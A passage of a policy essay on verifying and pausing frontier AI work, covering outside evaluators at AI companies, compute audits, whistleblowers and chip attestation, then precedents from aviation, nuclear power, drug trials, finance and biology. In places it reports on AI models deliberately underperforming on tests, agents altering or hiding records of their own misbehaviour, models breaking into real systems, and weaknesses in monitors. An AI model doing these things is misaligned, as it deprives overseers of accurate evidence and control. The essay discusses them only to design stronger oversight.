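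The US government can intervene even if the law stays as it is. In the summer of 2026 it intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios calls this improvised regulation. A government that improvises can favour one company over another more easily than one that has to follow a published procedure, so the fear of abuse is partly a reason to legislate.

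Protections against abuse make a slowdown less likely when it is needed. If a majority of the three assessors must find a danger and the government acts on 80 percent of their findings, the system stops about 72 percent of dangerous models, compared with 89.6 percent if the assessors could act alone. Letting the assessors impose a short hold without the government's consent would close much of that gap, and would be of little use to an administration that wanted to punish a company.

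## How outsiders would check what developers do

Assessors can stop a dangerous model only if they know that it exists and what it can do. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. A framework for slowing down therefore has to get reliable answers to five questions:

| Question | Evidence that would help | What could mislead outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| What can unreleased models do? | Tests of the newest internal models and records of their training | The company submits a weaker version, or the model underperforms on purpose |
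| Where does the compute go? | Chip inventories, job logs and electricity records | The company labels research as customer service or leaves chips out of the inventory |
| How much does AI contribute to research? | Usage logs, records of researchers' time and trends in test scores | Staff overestimate how much AI helps them |
| What has gone wrong? | Transcripts of agents' work, security alerts and staff reports | Nobody searches the right transcripts, or an agent alters them |
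| Has the company obeyed an order? | The same records from after the order took effect | The work moves to an affiliate or to undeclared chips |

### Levels of access

Most people see only what a company publishes. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Public documents can also leave out a company's doubts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate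 that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

An evaluator who reads the private version can find such gaps and test the company's reasoning. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than it did in the published evidence. But reviewers who see only a company's report cannot tell what the company left out.

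Asking questions helps outsiders check what a developer does. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators had internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

Evaluators can learn more by testing the models and safeguards themselves, but someone has to return later to check whether the company fixed any problems they found. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reports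 that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to stay at the company they evaluate, with offices, access badges and company laptops. In September, Amodei said they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether both its training process and its finished models are aligned. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

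On 15 October, a month after the commitment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's update also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

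The main advantage of permanent access is that evaluators can notice things they would not have known to ask about. They can also compare what a company does before and after an order to slow down. But six people can follow only a small part of a large company's work, and they see only the systems the company connects them to.

Outside scrutiny can expose problems even before the evaluators start reading. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found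 no further incidents of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other copies of Claude. Embedded evaluators could check a random sample of the transcripts with a different model.

### METR's November assessment

In the most thorough outside check so far, METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The work began on 12 August, before Amodei's commitment, so it tested deep access but not the full embedded arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews.

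Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training, compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model, but it could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

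Internal data made a large difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. METR could include unreleased models because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's staff.

The estimate is rough. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Most of the team judged the overall figure to be about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A rule that took effect when progress doubled, like Anthropic's threshold for automated research, could not rely on this measurement alone.

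It was even harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and speeding up staff's work does not speed up model improvement by the same amount.

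METR could not say how well the finding carried over to open-ended work, and it gave no separate figures for the different stages of training. It also did not verify how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, because Anthropic dropped that planned check midway through. This omission is important for pacing because the AI Futures Project's compute shares and Larsen and Dean's cap both depend on outsiders being able to make this kind of check.

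Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public cannot check this finding, which may be METR's most important for anyone deciding when to slow down.

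Anthropic had the right to block publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing. The November review probably differed because its team had seen much more information that competitors would want. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions, but they may be free to publish less of their evidence.

### Compute audits

A compute audit would start by establishing how many chips a company controls. Auditors can compare purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills with their own count of chips in the data centres. They would then check whether the company's job logs account for all the time those chips were available.

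Auditors cannot ignore small gaps in a company's chip logs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 73 million chip-hours in a month, and its logs account for 68 million. Repairs and idle time might explain the missing 7 percent. But if each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations per second, the missing 5 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of 1.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly twice the training threshold of 10^25 in Anthropic's legislative proposal.

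Auditors also have to check what the logged work was for. If 1 percent of the compute goes to disguised research and auditors examine 300 randomly chosen chip-hours, their sample has a 95 percent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.99^300). If they recognise disguised research only half the time, their chance of catching it falls to 78 percent. Work for outside customers is easier to confirm, because auditors can match it to accounts and payments.

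Such an audit can establish how a company used the chips it declared, but auditors would also need records from chip sellers and cloud providers to check for undeclared ones.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an undeclared data centre, or why a manager relabelled a project. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors as well.

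Whistleblower protections need to give employees a confidential way to reach the authorities, forbid retaliation and override confidentiality agreements. Interviewing randomly chosen employees would also help, because managers could not assume that anyone who spoke to an investigator had complained. An employee's report is usually not proof, since the employee may have misunderstood the project or hold a grudge, so investigators would need to check it against records.

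Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If 40 people know about a violation and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only five people know, the chance is 23 percent. As AI agents take over more research, a company will need fewer people to carry out a secret project, so whistleblowing will probably become less reliable just as the research becomes more dangerous.

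### Signed software and hardware checks

A signed software attestation is a cryptographic statement about what software a chip is running. A security processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The auditor uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of the approved software. Each request includes a new random number, so the company cannot reuse an old answer.

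A statement signed with a chip's key proves that the chip had loaded the approved software when it signed, provided nobody has extracted the key. The statement doesn't reveal the purpose of the work, because the same training program can serve safety or capability research. It also provides no information about other chips.

Hashes can also identify models. If the hash of the model that evaluators tested matches the hash of the one researchers are using, the developer did not submit a weaker version. To check how a model was made, auditors could have the developer record hashes of the model at regular points during training. They would later choose a stretch of training at random, rerun it and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. Rerunning 1 percent of the training takes about 1 percent of the original computation. A match is good evidence that the developer trained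 the model as declared over that stretch, but it does not rule out that the developer trained another model elsewhere.

Hardware checks depend less on the company's records. Electricity meters can show that a data centre has shut down, but they can't reliably show whether a running one is doing research or serving customers. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while many customer requests need only a small group of chips. Slow connections would make large training runs impractical without stopping most customer service. They would not prevent small experiments, and developers might find ways to train over slower connections. These checks are most useful between countries that don't trust each other's auditors.

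### Who pays and chooses the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has raised about $71 million in funding commitments within six months, so it does not depend on fees from the companies.

METR's personal ties to AI companies are a bigger concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work.

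Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The standard is sensible, but Anthropic still decides who meets it. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning evaluators from an approved list, rotating them between companies and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers.

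### Trade secrets

To guard against weak or overly friendly evaluators, Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators' work. This conflicts with companies' wish to protect their methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Anyone who wants to slow AI development has reason to take that argument seriously, even though it also serves Anthropic's interests.

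METR negotiated a partial solution that lets it disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Letting a few officials with suitable security clearance read the evidence seems a better compromise than publishing everything or relying on METR's word.

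Evaluators who work with several rival developers also become a target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company equipment reduces the risk of leaks, but could let the company see which files they open. A law could forbid companies from using records of this activity except to investigate a suspected leak.

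### Underperformance and tampering

Auditors can use private tests and extra training to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, but they also need to see how the company trained it. Cotra notes that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass. Access to the training process would let auditors see whether the company had trained the model on similar tests.

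The records may be unreliable. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. One way to do this is to copy logs immediately to a separate system that the agents cannot change. Evaluators could then compare the copies with the originals.

### The shortage of evaluators

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one developer. Repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly 12 full-time people. Covering all five questions at the start of this section would take about 60 people if each question needed as much work. That is affordable, but few people have the necessary skills, and the developers want to hire them too.

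Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let less experienced staff do more of the routine work, leaving experts to investigate unusual results. AI can also help. METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. Evaluators should preferably use another developer's model for this, or at least check a sample by hand, because a model that hides its own misbehaviour may also overlook it in the data.

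## How other fields stop dangerous work

Evaluators would be easier to train if AI had the established measurements and routines of older industries. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine, finance and biology have all had to stop dangerous work, and together they have tried many answers to the five questions about how a slowdown starts, works and ends.

A stop rule is more likely to work under the following conditions:

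- Someone can measure the danger, or something close to it.
- The work happens at a small number of known sites.
- People know a safe state to return to.
- Small failures happen often enough to teach people something before a large one.
- Whoever stops does not lose much to a rival.

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition about sites, since a handful of developers do most of the work in very large data centres. It falls well short of the other conditions.

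### Aviation

In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety standards. The FAA has too few engineers to check all the evidence, so the law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

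The FAA was supposed to delegate routine checks and keep the novel and critical ones. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft's new features included MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down if a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

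In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the employees who did these delegated checks said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House staff also found several cases in which these employees did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would need a clear duty to report to the regulator, no matter who pays them.

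The first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year lifetime. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

The FAA's own numbers made the short-term risk of that decision look small. Its estimate of 15 crashes was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the 387 in service by March 2019 had only about a 2 percent chance of a fatal crash in the seven months before the fix. But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly when MCAS misfired. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", and the House staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the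 FAA. Had the estimate assumed that one pilot in four would fail to react in time, the same calculation would have put the chance of a crash at about 44 percent. A limit on the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe would depend just as heavily on assumptions like this.

A second Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China acted first, ordering its airlines the next day to ground all 96 of their 737 MAX 8s, and Indonesia said it would do the same, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others had followed by 12 March. That evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

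The FAA changed its mind on 13 March, after Boeing showed its officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can activate. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing recommended the grounding that day. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that President Trump also publicly called for a grounding and that the FAA issued the order.

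The FAA wanted data showing a problem before it would stop the flights, while foreign regulators, who do not seem to have had better evidence, stopped them until someone could explain the crashes. Given two similar crashes in five months, the foreign regulators were right. AI regulators will face the same choice whenever a test is inconclusive.

The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* described China's decision to ground the plane as a challenge to American authority over aviation safety. But analysts whom Zhou and Wang cited saw little commercial benefit for China, because its competing jet, the C919, was still years from service. Chinese AI developers already have competing products, so Americans would be quicker to suspect China's motives if it called for a stop to an American model.

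The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), a two-page order grounding these planes, took effect immediately. It applied to US airlines everywhere and foreign airlines in US territory. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. With special permits, operators could fly the planes without passengers to storage or repairs, and Boeing could make experimental flights to test design changes. An airline that broke the order could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, which would last until the FAA decided the emergency was over.

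Much of this would work in an order to stop an AI project, especially the exemption for testing a fix and the instruction about what to do with work in progress. For example, a developer could stop a training run and save it without having to delete it.

The grounding lasted 20 months. FAA (2021) lists what had to happen before US airlines could carry passengers in the aircraft again:

- Boeing had to change the design, and the FAA had to confirm in its own test flights that the changes worked.
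- The FAA had to approve each airline's revised pilot training.
- Airlines had to do maintenance on the aircraft they had parked.
- FAA inspectors had to examine each newly built aircraft individually, a job the agency kept for itself.

Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the training, and each government decided for itself when to let the aircraft return. The FAA refused throughout to set a deadline. It could refuse because everyone agreed on what had gone wrong and could test whether Boeing had fixed it. Assessors reviewing a safety case for a frontier model would have neither advantage.

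The FAA has also slowed Boeing down without stopping it. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four key bolts. In response, the agency limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a kind of cap that Shepardson and Catchpole call unprecedented. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before the two crashes. After inspecting the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025). It supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros, and Boeing plans further increases of five about every six months.

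The Federal Aviation Administration's cap on Boeing's aircraft production is probably the closest precedent for pacing AI development. Boeing kept its customers and most of its income, and it could speed up only after inspectors confirmed it was ready. But inspectors can count finished aircraft, while AI regulators would have to measure compute, which may not track capability. The cap was also a penalty for one company's mistakes, and it left Boeing's competitor, Airbus, free to build as many aircraft as it could.

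A parked aircraft is safe, easy to count and hard to hide. It is harder to tell whether an AI company has stopped, and a stolen copy of a model keeps working after the developer has shut down its own. Competition is also fiercer in AI, where many customers could change supplier within days. Airlines could not quickly replace their 737s because Airbus already had years of orders to fill. The FAA acted only after 346 people had died in two crashes that investigators could compare, whereas a framework for AI would have to act on near misses.

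Aviation's ordinary approval process would be far too slow for AI, because AI developers replace their models within months. In August 2026 the FAA certified another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. FAA (2026) says the agency did or directly reviewed significant parts of the safety-critical work itself, which is a sensible reaction to the failures of delegation.

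### Nuclear power

The licence for a US nuclear reactor sets limits that force a shutdown if the plant crosses them. Engineers work out the conditions under which the plant is safe, and the limits follow from that analysis. In an example from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, engineers assume a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and that figure becomes the limit in the licence. The company that wants to run the plant proposes the limits, and the commission can add more.

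The federal rule, which appears in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, works in layers:

1. Automatic equipment has to respond early enough to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.
2. If the reactor exceeds the limit anyway, the operator must shut it down, notify the commission and find the cause. It cannot restart without the commission's permission.
3. The operator must also shut down if essential safety equipment stops working, unless the licence allows some other remedy, even if the reactor itself is running normally.

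Regulators could not easily copy the pressure limit, because AI has no comparable variable. Engineers can use physics to predict roughly what happens to a pipe at a given pressure, but nobody knows at what test score a model becomes able to escape control.

The rule about broken safety equipment is much more useful because it doesn't require anyone to measure the danger. An AI developer's licence could list the safeguards that must work while the developer tests or uses a powerful model, such as isolation from the internet and reliable monitoring. If one failed, the developer would have to stop testing or using the model until it had repaired the safeguard. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let their hacking evaluation continue after a monitoring alert. If that alert pointed to a failure of isolation, a rule like this would have required them to stop.

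The NRC can also close a plant over problems that instruments don't measure. On 24 March 1987 it received a tip that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours and the other, already down for refuelling, to stay down. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, and that managers either condoned it or should have known about it.

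The commission acted because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). There had been no accident, and the reactor had not exceeded a safety limit. An AI regulator would need the same power, because a company that ignores its own safety warnings is dangerous even if its latest model passes every test.

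The reactors stayed closed for two years. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commission voted 3–0 to allow a restart after the company retrained its operators and NRC staff judged that the changes addressed the root causes. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it was tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown. If the same is true for AI companies, the power to stop work will deter them more than fines will.

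The nuclear industry's own inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984, more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, according to the advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert. The inspectors worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. INPO could criticise and embarrass its members but could not shut down a reactor.

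INPO's main tool is peer pressure. It inspects every plant, and chief executives hear in private how theirs compare with the others. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors went from running about 60 percent of the time to more than 90 percent after the industry created INPO. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents the change as a surprising success for self-regulation. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though owners also had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running.

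The companies cooperated because, after Three Mile Island, every operator knew that one more bad accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The title of Rees's book describes this shared risk. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point about oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". The commission also thought that a government agency could never match the industry's expertise, but it wanted self-policing in addition to strong regulation.

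An AI equivalent of INPO, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, would have fewer companies to inspect than the original, which covers 66 sites and 26 utilities. AI developers may also share a fear that one company's disaster would bring harsh rules on all of them. But an AI developer that shares a safety method may help a direct competitor. Most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. Industry inspectors could still be good at finding AI problems early, but they would need a duty to report serious ones to a regulator that can act on them.

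### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. The FDA can object with a clinical hold, which prevents a trial from starting or stops one that has begun. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to participants and too little information to judge the risk, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

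Holds can be partial. For instance, the FDA might forbid higher doses or new participants while letting current patients continue treatment. It can order a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial cannot resume until the FDA allows it.

This procedure would suit AI well. A regulator could stop further training while customers kept using the existing model, and the deadlines would protect the company if the agency failed to answer. The regulator could also issue a hold because a developer had provided too little information, which would give companies a reason to be open.

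Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board, whose members should have no financial stake in the outcome. Patients and their doctors normally don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because knowing could bias the results, but the board sees the results for each group during the trial. It can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it. The sponsor usually makes the final decision but would find it hard to justify ignoring the board's recommendation.

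A heart trial in the 1980s shows how much these boards can matter. Doctors were giving the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that seemed to predict sudden death. In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but made patients more likely to die. Training an AI model to pass safety tests carries the same risk, because its test results could improve while the model becomes more dangerous.

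Monitoring boards also have to avoid stopping trials because of chance results. If a drug has no effect and the board checks the results five times using the usual 5 percent standard, the chance that at least one check will wrongly suggest an effect is about 14 percent. One common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming method, requires very strong evidence early on and less later. With five checks, the difference between the groups has to be about 4.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) at the first check, but only about 2.0 times at the last. Boards often stop trials on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, since stopping by mistake is usually less harmful than allowing more deaths.

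Evaluators who test every new AI model will have the same problem with false alarms, and could also agree in advance how strong the evidence has to be at each stage. They cannot copy the placebo group, however, because nobody can run a second world without the new model for comparison. The board's access to secret results would be easier to copy, and would suit the single auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed for all developers.

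Stopping a trial can also help a competitor. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant developed unexplained neurological symptoms. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one stayed paused for nearly seven weeks. Pfizer and Moderna continued their trials and won US emergency authorisation that December. AstraZeneca never won it, though the pause was only one of several reasons. The company still paused, partly because regulators would not have approved a vaccine from a company that ignored a possible injury. AI developers don't need comparable approval for most of their work, so they have less to gain from stopping voluntarily.

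### Finance

American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far in one day. They adopted the first version of this rule in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 percent in a day. The current version uses the S&P 500, an index of large companies. If the index is down 7 percent from the previous day's close at any time before 3:25 p.m., all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

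All US stock exchanges must pause trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The threshold is set in advance, so nobody has to decide on the day whether to stop, and no exchange can win business by staying open. The halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It gave traders time to think but did not remove the cause of the panic, and on 16 March the index still closed down 12 percent.

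A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day after it fell 7 percent. The two levels were so close that investors who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second. On 7 January the market reached both within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. AI companies might similarly rush to finish a training run before a limit took effect. Regulators could discourage this by applying the limit to runs already in progress.

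The stock market trading halt is a good model for a short, automatic hold that binds every developer at once. But AI developers would have to report their own measurements, possibly weeks late, whereas everyone can see the S&P 500 at the same moment. Prices also stop moving when trading stops, while AI developers' researchers and agents could keep working on whatever the hold did not cover.

Banks face a slower set of automatic rules, which Congress created in 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. The new system, called prompt corrective action, took away much of that discretion by tying penalties to a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses:

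| Capital level | What follows |
|---|---|
| Total capital below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise capital |
| Total capital below 6% of risk-weighted assets | Regulators must do more, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

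A bank that misses any of several required financial ratios faces the same series of restrictions. These begin while the bank can still recover, and the regulator has to justify leniency instead of intervention. Both features would be useful in AI, where officials will be under pressure to give a leading company more time. A developer that missed a safety standard might first lose permission to expand its research compute, and later have to stop its largest training runs.

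The weakness is that a bank can fail before its reported capital falls. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it collapsed on 10 March 2023. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, but accounting rules kept most of that loss out of the capital ratios. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Measurements of AI systems are much less mature than bank accounting.

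Bank supervisors are supposed to notice problems that the ratios don't show. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 open findings against it when it failed, but they had not forced it to fix the problems in time. Supervisors can also miss problems even when they work inside a bank. Dozens of federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan in 2012, when one of its offices lost about $6 billion on complicated trades. They had paid that office little attention, and the bank's reports to them had left out important information.

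These are reasons to give embedded AI evaluators wide access and real backing, not to do without them. Bank supervisors also have a reasonably safe way to close a bank, because the government insures most ordinary deposits and can often sell a failed bank over a weekend. Nobody has worked out how to take over a frontier AI company without losing the staff who understand its models.

### Research moratoria

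Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work before anyone was hurt. In July 1974, eleven prominent molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

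The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it almost universally. Few laboratories could do the work, their members knew each other, and anyone who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the results. The signers also gave up their own experiments. By contrast, most of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter about AI cannot stop their companies' research, and they did not promise to stop their own.

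About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still advised against a few experiments. The NIH issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

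The moratorium ended because scientists could contain the work while they learned more, not because anyone had proved it safe. A slowdown in AI might end the same way. But a weakened bacterium dies if it escapes, whereas an escaped AI model might be able to copy itself and keep working. AI researchers would need a containment method they trusted as much as the biologists trusted theirs, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they don't have one.

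The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so private companies were free to ignore them. A city could go further than the guidelines, and in 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a group of residents studied them. As soon as the work became valuable, competition gave researchers a reason to break or avoid the rules. In 1977 a university team racing to clone the insulin gene used a genetic tool that the NIH had not yet certified, and later had to destroy the material and repeat the work. In 1978 the young company Genentech and its partners made human insulin using synthetic DNA, which avoided much of the restriction on natural genes.

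Influenza researchers tried a voluntary pause in January 2012. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 researchers from laboratories around the world announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them. The pause lasted just over a year. Its supporters ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules, but researchers with American funding had to wait for the US government to finish its own.

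The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that handled dangerous microbes. Officials stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. They also asked scientists who already had funding, public or private, to pause such experiments voluntarily. The definition covered some work that officials had not meant to delay, and the NIH later exempted several projects. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review that the riskiest proposals had to pass before receiving funding.

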